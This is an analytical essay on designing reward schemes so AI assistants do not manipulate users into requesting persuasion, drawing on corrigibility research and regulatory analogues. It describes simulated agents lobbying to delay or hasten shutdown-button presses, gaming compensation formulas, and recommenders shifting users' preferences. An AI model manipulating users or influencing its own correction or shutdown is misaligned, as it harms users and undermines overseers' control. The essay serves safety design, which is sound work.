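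Preferences still drifted in every version, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because simulated users come to like what they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one because it keeps showing people the topic they already prefer. Good recommendations therefore change users' tastes even when the recommender has no incentive to change them.

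The earlier method, from Krueger and colleagues, moved recommenders between environments so that none could benefit from the users it had changed. When Farquhar and colleagues tested this, it reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. That early result was misleading, because the method later made the recommenders more accurate and preferences ended up drifting further.

The same can happen with requests. Suppose the most useful opening reply to the man with the CV mentions his six years in one job, because the layout should draw attention to what he achieved there. The remark makes the first reply 0.3 better, so with the request fixed at "not asked", this opening scores 2.3 and the neutral one scores 2. Training therefore selects the opening with the remark, and the share of users who ask to be talked into leaving rises from 10% to 25%, even though training gave no credit for requests.

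The path-specific objective makes an assistant safe only if the delicate state is stable against accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate stability with the distinction between safety and security in computing. A system that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their files is safer against accidents, but no more secure against an intruder, who can type the same words. Requiring a secret password would help with both. Path-specific objectives suit states that accidents seldom damage but that deliberate manipulation could.

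Besides political beliefs, Farquhar and colleagues expect stability in systems that developers can isolate, such as the program that calculates a reward. They accept that stability is a matter of degree and that only evidence can show how stable a state is. An experiment can show that a state is unstable by finding ordinary behaviour that harms it, but no experiment can cover all ordinary behaviour.

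A request seems less stable than a political opinion, because the user can change it with one sentence. One item in a list led the TechRadar writer to read about celebrities for half an hour, though people may be slower to ask for persuasion than for facts.

Farquhar and colleagues also warn of cases where the useful action and the harmful effect regularly go together. The content that most interests a user, given what he already believes, might also radicalise him, in which case a recommender would steadily radicalise him as a side effect of interesting him. Likewise, a careers assistant that gives frank advice may unsettle people precisely when its advice is good.

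Carroll and colleagues therefore define an incentive for influence more broadly. On their definition, an objective creates one if every policy that is optimal for it changes how the person develops, compared with a system that does nothing, even if the change is a side effect. They argue that the recommender simulation is itself a reason to doubt that real settings are usually stable. By their standard, the careers assistant in the last example would have an incentive to influence requests, even though it has no control incentive on them.

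Both definitions are useful to a designer. The test for a control incentive shows whether training would favour an opening because it leads to requests, while the broader definition shows whether requests will rise. An assistant can pass the test for a control incentive even if requests will rise.

### Effects that no experiment can isolate

Farquhar and colleagues concede that their objective needs path-specific effects that experiments can't identify beyond a single time step. The problem arises when one variable lies on both a permitted and a forbidden path.

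Suppose the remark about long stays worries the man. His worry makes him more likely to ask for persuasion, which is the forbidden path, and makes a reassuring second reply more valuable to him, which is a permitted path. Scoring the remark requires a hypothetical case in which he is worried when he receives the reassurance but decides whether to ask as if he had never been worried. This case can't occur in a real conversation, so a developer could not observe it even by randomly assigning openings to a million users.

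Even the simple version of the example rests on an unstated assumption of this kind, because it values persuasion at 10 for anyone who asks. Users who ask on their own may respond better than those who ask only after a leading remark, and a developer can't always tell from the conversation which group a user belongs to.

In a simulation, the problem largely disappears because the developer controls the simulated user. The developer can run the same user twice with the same random draws, keep the worry from one run and take the decision to ask from the other. This is straightforward if the simulator stores worry as a separate number. If a language model plays the user, worry exists only in the text, so the developer has to approximate by instructing the model not to ask for persuasion. The result is then only as accurate as the simulator. For real users, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that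 milder assumptions may sometimes be enough to bound the effect.

They also reply that every baseline that meets the first condition removes the control incentive, even if it estimates the path-specific effect badly. In the running example, 10% of users ask after a neutral opening. If the developer wrongly estimated 30%, the neutral opening would still score higher than the leading one, at 4.4 to 3.9. Such an error can make the assistant prepare too much or too little for requests, but it does not reward the assistant for producing them.

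That protection covers only requests that the program recognises. A man who writes "I suppose I really should leave" has not explicitly asked for anything. If the assistant responds with persuasion and the scorer gives credit for it, the conversation affects the reward by a path that bypasses R. Training could then favour openings that lead to such hints. Farquhar and colleagues list similar difficulties for their method in general: designers must decide which variables the diagram contains, observe the delicate state at least partly, and make an ethical choice about what to treat as delicate.

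### Which assistant is neutral

If the baseline is a neutral assistant, someone has to define "neutral". Carroll and colleagues face the same problem, since their definitions compare an AI system with one that takes no action. They admit that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and advise more caution about influence in those cases.

For a recommender, random articles are at least a possible standard. An assistant that ignores the man's CV is not a sensible comparison, because he would then go elsewhere or give up. A developer might instead choose:

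- a model with instructions to do exactly what the user asks and add nothing;
- the previous version of the same assistant;
- a human professional doing the same job.

The first never mentions a problem the user has overlooked, so it gives a low rate of requests. It treats requests that follow from an honest warning as if they would not have occurred. The third may give a higher rate, because a good careers adviser does raise such problems, but advisers also steer people.

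The previous version is the cheapest baseline to run and perhaps the most dangerous. If side effects make each version prompt slightly more requests than the one before, each rise becomes part of the next baseline, so every version would look almost neutral. A developer could avoid this by keeping one early version as the permanent baseline, but new assistants would then be compared with an increasingly outdated one.

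Decoupled approval, which Farquhar and colleagues count as a special case of their method, uses the current policy as the default and draws a separate sample from it. The reply being trained can't affect that sample, so training doesn't reward it for the requests it provokes. But if the assistant drifts towards leading openings for some other reason, the default drifts with it.

These problems do limited damage. None of the three standards gives the assistant an incentive to induce requests, since none depends on the reply in training. The choice of standard does affect how much the assistant prepares for persuasion. It matters most in the stricter version, where the neutral assistant determines which requests earn credit.

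### Lock-in and the costs of other baselines

Carroll and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which is that any choice of baseline involves a judgment about how people ought to change. For an AI that can change how a person judges it, they compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment counts:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Can reward changing the person |
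| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock the person in |
| Natural-shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving on natural change |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, if the AI leaves natural change alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves one-step influence and reduces ability |
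| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The study found no objective that avoids both undesirable influence and excessive caution. The initial, natural-shifts and constrained objectives are the most similar to the baselines for requests.

Carroll and colleagues show that judging everything by a person's initial preferences can cause what they call reward lock-in, even though it seems to remove any reason to change those preferences. Suppose the developer first measures the preferences of Bob, the user in their conspiracy example, when he already believes the theories. The best policy by that measure is to keep showing him such content. If he happened to return to his earlier views, the system would try to convert him again, against his wishes at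 that point. Remeasuring his preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him believing the theories, he will report that he likes believing them.

Following a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, so an AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and now values each further step at −10. The AI continues to encourage him because his original preferences still favor it.

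Judging by the preferences Derek would have had without the AI doesn't help him. He would have kept his ambition and never acted on it, so under the natural-shifts objective, the AI should still make him a poet. Carroll and colleagues trace the idea behind this objective partly to the formula of Farquhar and colleagues. The objective doesn't hold people to their earlier preferences, but it gives an AI no credit for helping them develop better judgment than they would have reached alone, which is largely the purpose of teaching and therapy.

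The constrained objective goes further and forbids the AI from altering the natural course of a person's preferences at all. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the AI can satisfy it only by doing nothing.

These objections are weaker when the delicate state is a request. The baseline only determines whether the assistant may treat Derek as someone who has asked, so holding the request fixed doesn't make his old ambition the standard for judging his life. The scorer can still use his current opinion of the help's quality.

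A form of lock-in can still occur. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If her request is held fixed at its earlier value, the assistant gets no reward for following the new instruction, even if she has thought carefully and changed her mind.

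Fixing the request at its value in the current turn can cause the opposite problem. If an assistant carries requests over from one session to the next, a request it accidentally provoked on Monday is treated as given on Tuesday, and the assistant earns full credit for persuading the user again. Letting requests expire at the end of each session would limit this problem.

The drawback of a natural baseline also applies here. Some smokers don't know that an assistant can help them quit. A plain offer of help would lead some of them to ask, and they might be grateful for it later. But if scoring fixes the request rate at that of an assistant that never offers help, the offer gets no credit for the requests it prompts. Training will then remove the offer if it makes the first reply even slightly longer or less relevant.

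ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, would allow some offers of this kind. It accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every judgment the person could come to have, and then picks an accepted policy that no other accepted policy improves on. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor undecided, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about the best career, but all three would think that staying stuck is worst, so an AI may encourage either choice. An offer to help a smoker quit might pass, if she would approve of it both before and after quitting. Talking the man into resigning would probably fail, because he would object while he still wanted to keep his job. The designer would need to know all these judgments in advance, which is much harder than recording whether somebody asked.

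### Use with language models

A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that trains a language model with a path-specific objective. The closest experiment concerns deception in a game. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) used the objective to remove the paths that gave an agent a reason to deceive. It compared this method with shielding, in which a monitor replaces any unsafe policy it finds with a safe reference policy. Both methods prevented deception, but shielded agents tended to earn more reward.

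A shield for a request rule could estimate how many users would ask after a given reply and use a neutral reply instead if the number was too high, whatever the cause. In the earlier example, the useful remark about the man's six years in one job raises requests from 10% to 25%. The shield could block that remark even though the assistant had no incentive to raise requests, whereas a path-specific objective would allow it.

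The shield would also stop some remarks that users need to hear. The assistant would still benefit from any leading opening remark whose effect the monitor underestimated, unless training had removed the reward for requests.

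## Removing the reward difference that a request makes

A leading opening increases the assistant's expected reward because a request raises the value of the next reply from 2 to 10. Holding the request fixed gives the opening no credit for that increase. A developer can instead correct the reward and leave the user free to ask, so that the assistant's expected total reward is the same whether or not the user asks.

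In the running example, the correction is a deduction of 8 whenever the user asks. Persuasion after a request then earns 10 − 8 = 2, the same as ordinary help for a user who has not asked:

- Neutral: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2
- Leading: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.5

The assistant still learns to persuade well, because once the smoker has asked for help quitting, it loses the 8 whatever it writes next. Good persuasion then earns it 2, a weak attempt worth 6 before the deduction earns −2, and ordinary help earns −6. The deduction has to depend on whether she asks rather than on whether the assistant persuades. If the assistant lost 8 only when it persuaded, persuasion and ordinary help would both earn 2 after a request, and it would have no reason to do what she asked.

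### Origins in work on shutdown buttons

The idea comes from research on how to switch off an AI that might resist. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI has a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

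The AI maximises a number u, its utility. For every outcome in which a chosen event happens, Armstrong replaces u with

u − (average u if the event happens) + (average u if it does not)

Both averages cover only outcomes with the same history up to the event. He proves that the agent's decisions before the event then no longer depend on how likely the event is. The designer must be able to alter u but doesn't have to understand it. In the running example, the formula gives 10 − 10 + 2 = 2, which is the same as deducting 8 from the original 10.

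*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the same idea with a shutdown button. In its model, as in the two-reply conversation, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent pursues a normal goal, U_N, if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown goal, U_S, if somebody does. The paper proves that the agent will give up some reward to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to bring about the press if it is too high. In the second case, the agent might even do harm on purpose so that the programmers shut it down. An assistant that earns 10 after a request and 2 without one likewise has an incentive to bring about the request.

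They therefore calculate a separate correction for each first action a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The first term compensates the agent for what it loses through a press, and the second cancels what it gains.

A separate calculation is necessary because the first reply can change what a request is worth. In the earlier example, asking the man about his savings cost 0.5 and raised the value of later persuasion from 10 to 13. With a constant deduction of 8, a request would then leave the assistant with 5. An opening that asked about savings and also led him to ask for persuasion would cost 1 in all and earn

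0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 − 1 = 2.8

which beats the neutral opening's 2. If the developer recalculates the correction, the deduction rises to 11 and the same opening earns only 1.

### When the deduction is wrong

Suppose that requested persuasion is really worth 12 but the deduction stays at 8. A request now leaves the assistant with 4:

- Neutral: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2
- Leading: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 2.7

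The leading opening again earns more reward. This can happen even if the developer set the deduction correctly, because the assistant may have become more persuasive in training since then.

A leading opening increases the assistant's expected reward when the shortfall in the deduction, multiplied by the rise in the share of users who ask, exceeds the reward the assistant loses by using the opening. Here the deduction can fall short by up to 1 before this happens. If the assistant lost only 0.1 by using the opening, the limit would be 0.2. Soares and colleagues point out that compensation for shutdown likewise has to be more exact when an agent loses less by manipulating.

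Too large a deduction gives the assistant a reason to discourage requests. If requested persuasion were worth only 8, the assistant would earn nothing after a request, and the neutral opening would earn 1.8. An opening that discouraged everyone from asking would earn 1.9, even with 0.1 subtracted for using it, so the smoker might never ask for help.

A deduction that is right on average can also fail. Suppose requested persuasion is worth 12 units of reward with half of the users and 8 with the other half, and the developer deducts 10 for everyone. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart gains by leading the first to ask and discouraging the second. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings learned to make such distinctions, so the developer needs to estimate the right deduction for each user, or at least for each recognisable group.

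Even Soares and colleagues' formula has a loophole, which they illustrate with a coin toss. Their agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can also build an arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. When the button is pressed, the formula compensates the agent with what it expects when the button goes unpressed. Once the arm is in place, the button goes unpressed only after heads, so the compensation is 10. The agent therefore expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, and it builds the arm.

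An assistant could exploit the formula in the same way. Suppose ordinary help scores 3 with easy users and 1 with difficult ones, and half of the users belong to each group. If an opening leads every difficult user to ask for persuasion, only easy users remain among those who don't ask. The formula then gives a reward of 3 for every conversation instead of 2, so the assistant gains from the opening even if using it lowers the reward by 0.5. The developer can prevent this by calculating the correction for the individual user after he has asked. The assistant then receives 1 for a difficult user whether or not he asks.

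That calculation needs an estimate of what would have happened without the request. Armstrong warned that if the agent becomes certain of the event beforehand, the formula divides zero by zero. He therefore preferred an event such as a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. A request is a poor substitute because, if nearly everyone makes one after a certain remark, the developer has hardly any conversations for estimating what ordinary help would have been worth.

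### A factory that lobbies against its stop button

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step, it can build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars while using the remaining capacity for lobbying. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after the sixth step. The agent's lobbying power is the number of steps by which one lobbying action can shift the button press.

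The agent obeyed the button whenever people pressed it, but it gave up production to delay the press. In these traces, p is a step of petrol production, > is lobbying for delay, # is the button press, and e is a step of electric production. Dots mark repetition.

| Lobbying power | Actions without a correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | `ppppp>p#eee…` | People press one step late |
| 0.5 | `>>>…>p#eee…` | The agent lobbies from the first step |
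| 1.0 | `ppppp>>>…>p#` | People press only at the very end |
| 2.0 | `ppppp>p>p>p…` | People never press |
| 5.0 | `ppppp>pppp>pppp…` | People never press |

Holtman then added a safety layer. When the button is pressed, the layer gives the agent a reward equal to what it could still have received under the old goal, minus what it can receive under the new one. At all five levels, the agent now built petrol cars for six steps, did no lobbying, and switched to electric cars after the button was pressed.

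This agent lobbied against a command because it lowered the agent's reward, while an assistant that induces requests seeks a command because it raises the assistant's reward. In both cases, an action affects a command and the command affects the reward. Holtman's simulations include both directions of the effect on reward. With lobbying power at 0.6, he varied the reward for an electric car after the button press. When that reward was 1.5, the agent lobbied to delay the press. At 2, the same as the reward for a petrol car before the press, it did not lobby. At 2.5 it lobbied people to press the button sooner, and at 3 it did so from the first step. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes agents that aim at their own shutdown. It discusses the worry that they would manipulate people into shutting them down, but argues that the problem is not so serious.

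*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a closer parallel to an induced request. A robot at a concert hall hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later serves alcohol at the bar. Half of the visitors are adults, and judging a visitor's age by looks gives the right answer two times out of three. The robot earns 1 for serving a visitor who has a wristband. It loses 1 if it asks to see ID, or if humans, who check 1% of visitors, find that it made a mistake.

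If the robot gives wristbands only to visitors who look adult, its expected reward is about 0.50 per visitor. Giving one to everybody raises that to 0.99, so the robot does so. The wristband permits the robot to serve a visitor, as a request permits an assistant to persuade a user. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a correction between handing out wristbands and serving drinks that cancels the expected reward from selling drinks. The robot then goes back to giving wristbands only to visitors who look adult, and it still serves anyone who has one.

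### How a correction can create new incentives

Holtman also tested a correction that compared the two goals from one step before the press. If the agent had just built nine petrol cars while lobbying, the comparison counted each car as 2 under the old goal and −2 under the new one. The total difference of 36 became a bonus for the press. Later rewards counted for less, so the agent had a reason to collect the bonus early, and it lobbied for an earlier press when it had enough lobbying power. A program that started its comparison one turn too early could likewise create a bonus for requests.

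The subtraction can cause trouble even when the timing is right. *utility indifference*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, cites the maxim "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". If the reward the agent can get after a command is subtracted, the agent gains when the calculation makes that reward look small. Holtman found a case in which the agent built a device to sabotage electric production only in the imagined future used for the subtraction. The agent then lobbied for an earlier button press to collect the difference.

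For an assistant, the weak point would be the data the developer uses to set the deduction. If the assistant persuaded badly in test conversations, the developer might deduct only 5 for a request that was actually worth 8 more than ordinary help. Training would reward persuading badly in tests only if it gave credit for the tests' effect on later deductions, so the developer should keep the tests separate from training.

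### Lobbying that survives the safety layer

In Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), people can replace the agent's goal through an input terminal. Without a correction, the agent has a reason to manipulate them into uploading a goal that gives it more reward, perhaps infinitely more. A safety layer therefore adds a balancing term each time the goal changes, equal to the value of continuing under the old goal minus the value of continuing under the new one. In a first toy world, much like the earlier factory, this term suppressed lobbying at every level of power tested.

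In a second toy world, people attack the factory if the agent ignores an update and keeps making petrol cars they don't want. They do this after about three steps, when they conclude that something is broken. The attack destroys the factory's ability to build petrol cars but not electric ones. The agent can delay it by lobbying.

The attack never takes place, because the agent obeys the update. But the balancing term depends on an imagined future in which people have made the update and the agent goes on building petrol cars. In that future people do attack, so the compensation is less than the agent would have earned if its goal had not been changed, and the agent gains by delaying the update. It lobbied at powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, nor at 1.0 or above. Holtman finds the lack of lobbying at 1.0 and above encouraging. The agent probably doesn't lobby there because a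 more powerful agent can hold off the imagined attack more easily, which makes the compensation nearly complete.

The balancing term measured what the agent would earn by ignoring the update, when it should have measured what the agent would earn if there were no update. A developer could make the same mistake by giving ordinary help to users who have asked for persuasion and recording their ratings. These users might be annoyed and rate the help at 1 instead of 2. The deduction would then be 9, leaving the assistant with 1 after a request and 2 without one, so it would gain by discouraging requests.

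*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a related fault. If the compensation equals the reward a system expects once it reaches the point where people can shut it down, the system may still gain by avoiding that point. The paper suggests setting the compensation to the reward the system would expect if it avoided shutdown.

Holtman's agents had perfect knowledge of their toy worlds, so the lobbying that remained came entirely from the design of the correction. A developer working with real users would also have to deal with estimation errors.

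### Compared with holding the request fixed

| | Holding the request fixed | Removing the reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must estimate | How often users would ask, and how the conversation would then go | What a request adds to the reward, for each user |
| Result of a wrong estimate | Too much or too little preparation for requests | An incentive to induce or discourage requests |
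| Requests in training | Set by the program | Made by the user |
| Preparation for requests | Only if the baseline gives them some chance | None, if the correction is exact |

The correction's main practical advantage is that it can use conversations in which real people decide whether to ask, whereas holding the request fixed requires a simulated user.

An exact correction also makes the assistant behave as if nobody will ever ask. Soares and colleagues prove the equivalent for their agent, and add that it will not give up anything, however small, to make new machinery respond to a shutdown command. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent stopped production in the sixth step to build extra petrol equipment, which it never used because the update came right afterwards. In another, it would not give up a single car to prevent a fault that would later end its electric production. Likewise,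 a corrected assistant would not ask the man about his savings, even if he was almost certain to ask for persuasion next.

The assistant also becomes indifferent to how requests reach it. Suppose the smoker writes something that may or may not be a request. The assistant ends up with a reward of 2 either way, through persuasion if she is asking and ordinary help if she isn't, so it has little reason to give up even 0.1 to find out what she meant. It might also leave out a line telling users that they can ask for help quitting, because the line makes the reply longer. Holtman warns of a physical version of this problem, in which an agent takes its input terminal apart for spare parts.

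Holding the request fixed solves part of the problem. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) calls the equivalent method for shutdown "causal indifference" and classes it as a kind of path-specific objective. An agent trained this way prepares for instructions because its score covers the case in which one arrives. But it has no incentive to inform the person who gives them, so an assistant would still gain nothing by telling the smoker that she may ask.

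A developer can restore some of this preparation with a separate reward. Holtman penalised the factory agent by 10,000 if it lost the ability to earn at least 5 after a press, and the agent then paid for the maintenance. The penalty did not depend on when people pressed the button, so it gave the agent no reason to lobby. For an assistant, the developer could add conversations that begin with a request and score how well the assistant recognises and carries out that request. The assistant cannot have induced a request in the user's opening message, so these conversations would not reward it for seeking one.

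Another option is to correct only part of the difference. With a 90% correction, Holtman's agent avoided building a second assembly line that it could not stop, but it lobbied a little. In the running example, a 90% correction deducts 7.2, and the neutral opening scores only slightly higher than the leading one, 2.08 to 1.98. The leading opening would score higher if its own penalty were less than 0.4.

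If the fixed value comes from a neutral assistant, the two approaches also differ in how they treat a request that has already been made. Armstrong and O'Rourke tried a similar version with their robot, rewarding it as if each visitor had the wristband he would have received after an ID check. The robot then served only visitors whom it believed to be adults. They note that this method is unsuitable when people need the real event to control the agent, because the reward depends on the imagined event instead. With the correction, the reward depends on the real wristband, even if a teenager received it by mistake. A corrected assistant would likewise act fully on the request from the man with the CV, even if its own stray remark had prompted him to make it.

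## Accepting only requests that the user starts

Besides correcting the reward, a developer can check how each request arose and let the assistant act only on user-initiated requests, meaning those the assistant did not first raise, offer or hint at. The smoker's request passes this check because she brought up the cost of cigarettes herself and the assistant only answered her question. The request from the man with the CV fails if the remark about long stays in one job counts as a hint.

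The check also changes what training rewards. In the running example, suppose a program catches a share d of the requests that follow a leading opening, and the assistant may then give only ordinary help, worth 2. The leading opening earns

0.6 × [(1 − d) × 10 + d × 2] + 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 6.3 − 4.8d

A leading opening earns less on average than the neutral opening's 2.8 once the program catches about 73% of the requests it induces. An imperfect check can therefore remove the advantage of leading if its errors are spread evenly across openings. But a leading opening that the program always misses still earns 6.3, so training will favour openings that the program fails to catch.

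### Five ways a request can arise

The table ranks requests by how much room the assistant had to bring them about, starting with the least.

| How the request arises | Example | Case for accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing setting | Before discussing his work, the man switches on "challenge my career choices" | Nothing in this conversation could have affected his choice |
| Unprompted request | He opens by asking the assistant to talk him into resigning | He has decided what he wants help with |
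| Yes to a neutral offer | "I can give you the facts, argue for staying, argue for leaving, or keep to the CV" | He learns what he can have |
| Yes to a loaded offer | "Shall I show you what staying could cost you?" | He can see what the assistant is offering and may refuse |
| Request after a planted worry | He asks after the remark about long stays | Any stricter line penalises honest warnings |

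Accepting only standing settings is the easiest rule to enforce, because the setting is fixed before the conversation starts. But a setting is the least specific kind of request. Someone who asked in January to be challenged about his career may not want that in June, a week after losing a colleague. The smoker who asks for persuasion halfway through a conversation would not get it.

Settings also need testing, because a model may respond to their wording instead of their meaning. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes such a test for shopping agents. The test uses five levels of standing instruction, from buying only when certain to just buying the best match. It also uses 24 paraphrases of one instruction and eight edits that change only irrelevant details, such as the order of clauses. A developer could test a persuasion setting the same way and reject any model that becomes pushier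 when only the order of clauses changes.

If the assistant also accepts unprompted requests, the smoker's request qualifies. The definition of a user-initiated request sets its limit there, which disadvantages users who never learn that they could ask.

Accepting a yes to a neutral offer would help those users, but it would also reward the assistant for making offers. Suppose a neutral offer raises the share of users who ask from 10% to 30% and lowers the reward by 0.1 because it lengthens the reply. The expected reward for the opening is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 4.3 instead of 2.8, so the assistant learns to make the offer in every conversation. The reward also favors the most persuasive wording that passes the checker. One test of neutrality is whether a man who wants to keep his job could accept the offer as readily as one who wants to leave.

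A loaded offer fails that test because it already contains part of the pitch, so the assistant has begun to influence the user before he asks. One can argue for accepting his answer anyway, since adults agree to hear sales pitches every day and know what they are agreeing to. But accepting requests that follow a worry the assistant planted leaves only the plain request rule, with all its weaknesses.

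### Questions to drug companies

Regulators have used rules of this kind for decades. In the United States, companies may sell a drug only for uses that the Food and Drug Administration has found safe and effective. Doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for other, "off-label" uses, but a company that promotes such a use risks breaking the law. The company may hold the best data on that use, so the agency lets it answer people who ask about it.

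The FDA's *Responding to Unsolicited Requests for Off-Label Information* (2011), a draft guidance, defines unsolicited requests as those that people "completely independent" of the company initiate. If the company or its representatives prompted a request "in any way", the request is solicited. The draft lists evasions that the agency foresaw:

- A sales representative mentions an unapproved use and invites the doctor to request more information.
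- An exhibition stand displays the words "Coming Soon, a new use for Product X".
- The wording of a phone number or web address implies that off-label information is available.
- A company encourages customers to post videos about how they use its product, and viewers then ask about an off-label use in one of them.
- A website has menus of diseases that lead to prepared answers.

The menus closely resemble the suggested questions that some assistants display. The videos are the most far-reaching case, because the FDA attributes the question to the company's invitation even though a customer chose the use and a stranger asked about it.

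Even when a question is unsolicited, the FDA allows a company to reply only with balanced information, never promotion. The company should narrow the question if it is too broad, then answer it specifically and privately, including data that cast doubt on the use. Medical or scientific staff should write the answer without input from sales and marketing, and the company should keep a record of the question, the answer and any follow-up. An assistant under a request rule may go on to persuade the user, which is a reason for the rule to be at least as strict as the FDA about who started the conversation.

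The FDA never finalised the draft, and in February 2026 still listed it as non-binding and not for implementation, although the agency's policy of allowing answers to unsolicited questions goes back to at least 1982. A company that answers in a way the draft doesn't recommend does not automatically break the law, but it loses the agency's assurance that the answer will not count as evidence of an unapproved intended use. The draft has no figures on how many questions companies prompt, so it identifies likely evasions but doesn't show that the rule prevents them.

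### Crypto firms outside the European Union

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) bars firms based outside the EU from serving a client in the EU unless the client requests the service at their "own exclusive initiative". Lawyers call this reverse solicitation.

Firms had already abused a similar exemption in an older law on investment services. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2021) warned that some were using clauses in their terms of business, or pop-up boxes marked "I agree", to have clients declare that every transaction was their own idea. MiCA therefore denies the exemption to any firm that solicits, promotes or advertises in the EU, whatever a contract or disclaimer states. A client's request also does not entitle the firm to market new types of product to that client.

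ESMA's *Final Report on the guidelines on reverse solicitation* (2024) says supervisors should read "solicitation" broadly and "own exclusive initiative" narrowly, and decide on the facts. ESMA considered counting only direct offers, or only advertisements for a specific product, but rejected both definitions because firms could easily get around them. An influencer can solicit on a firm's behalf without a contract or payment. Training material is acceptable if it is purely educational, but not if it sends the audience to the firm's website.

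Most firms and associations that responded to the consultation found the marketing restrictions too tight, and many said the definition would rule out reverse solicitation altogether. ESMA replied that it did not intend to cover advertising that wasn't meant for the EU. It said the restrictions should apply only if a firm intends to reach EU clients, or at least knows that it is very likely to reach a significant number of them.

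Some respondents suggested a cap on the number of transactions under the exemption. ESMA answered that a high number may be a good sign of a breach, but that staying under a cap would not show that clients had really started the transactions. Similarly, a daily limit on how many users an assistant persuades would not show that those users had really asked to be persuaded.

ESMA published the final *Guidelines on situations in which a third-country firm is deemed to solicit* in February 2025. Most national authorities had confirmed by late June 2026 that they comply, according to *Reverse Solicitation After MiCA's Transitional Period* by the law firm Ecovis. Belgium, Poland and Romania counted as non-compliant by default because they had not yet formally designated a supervisor. On 3 July, the Belgian regulator FSMA stated in *Guidelines on situations in which a third-country firm is deemed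 to solicit* (2026) that it uses ESMA's guidelines in its supervision.

There is little evidence of their effect, and it comes from an interested party. *Protecting EU Sovereignty in the Crypto Market*, by Bitpanda, an exchange with an EU licence, says that enforcement is uneven and that some foreign firms still gain EU users. If that is right, a clear definition has not been enough without consistent enforcement.

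### Assisted dying in Victoria

Victoria, in Australia, legalised voluntary assisted dying for terminally ill adults in 2017 and forbade doctors to raise the subject with patients. *How the Doctrine of Double Effect Rhetoric Harms Patients* counts fifteen reminders in the Act that practitioners must not initiate or suggest it. The Act also makes it an offence for anyone to use dishonesty or undue influence, or to try to induce a person to request assisted dying. The patient must make at least three requests, with at least nine days between the first and the last.

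*Barriers to connecting with the voluntary assisted dying system in Victoria, Australia* found that patients who don't know they must raise assisted dying first may never do so. Some may be waiting for their doctor to mention it, which the doctor isn't allowed to do. Others knew the rule but still found it hard to ask. One family caregiver recalled how nervous a man with cancer had been about asking, although he got on well with his doctor. The board that oversees the scheme reported that doctors, patients and families had "constantly highlighted this as a barrier".

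Clinicians disagree about such a ban. New Zealand has a similar one, which covers any discussion that is "in substance" about assisted dying, including hints. In *Health care providers' early experiences of assisted dying in Aotearoa New Zealand*, one clinician found the ban reassuring because it gave confidence that the decision came entirely from the patient. Others thought it unethical to stay silent. A hospital specialist pointed out that, under the law, clinicians are trusted to detect coercion by families but not to refrain from coercion themselves.

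Victoria's Parliament passed amendments on 18 November 2025 that drop the ban, but they take effect only from April 2027, so the old law still applied throughout 2026 (Victorian Department of Health, *Health practitioners information on voluntary assisted dying*). *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025* (Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement as the government introduced it. Under that version, a doctor may raise assisted dying only during a discussion of end-of-life care, and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the patient also knows about treatment, palliative care and their likely outcomes. A clinician who conscientiously objects must provide information that the health department has approved, including where to find help.

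Victoria used to accept only unprompted requests. It now also accepts requests that follow a neutral offer from a doctor, with conditions on when the doctor may make the offer and what else it must contain. The research explains the change, but it doesn't show how many patients the earlier ban on offers protected from pressure, or how many died without learning that they could ask, because neither group leaves a record.

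### What counts as prompting

"Prompted in any way" is a workable test for a sales representative, who talks to a doctor now and then about a few products. An assistant contributes half of every conversation, and almost any request follows from something it wrote. A developer therefore needs a narrower test, which a program or a reviewer could apply as follows:

1. Identify what the user wants to be persuaded of, and any reasons he gives for wanting it.
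2. Find where the subject and each reason first came up.
3. Check whether the assistant offered persuasion or hinted that it was available.
4. If the user raised the subject and the reasons himself, or the assistant raised them only in answer to his question, and it made no offer, accept the request.
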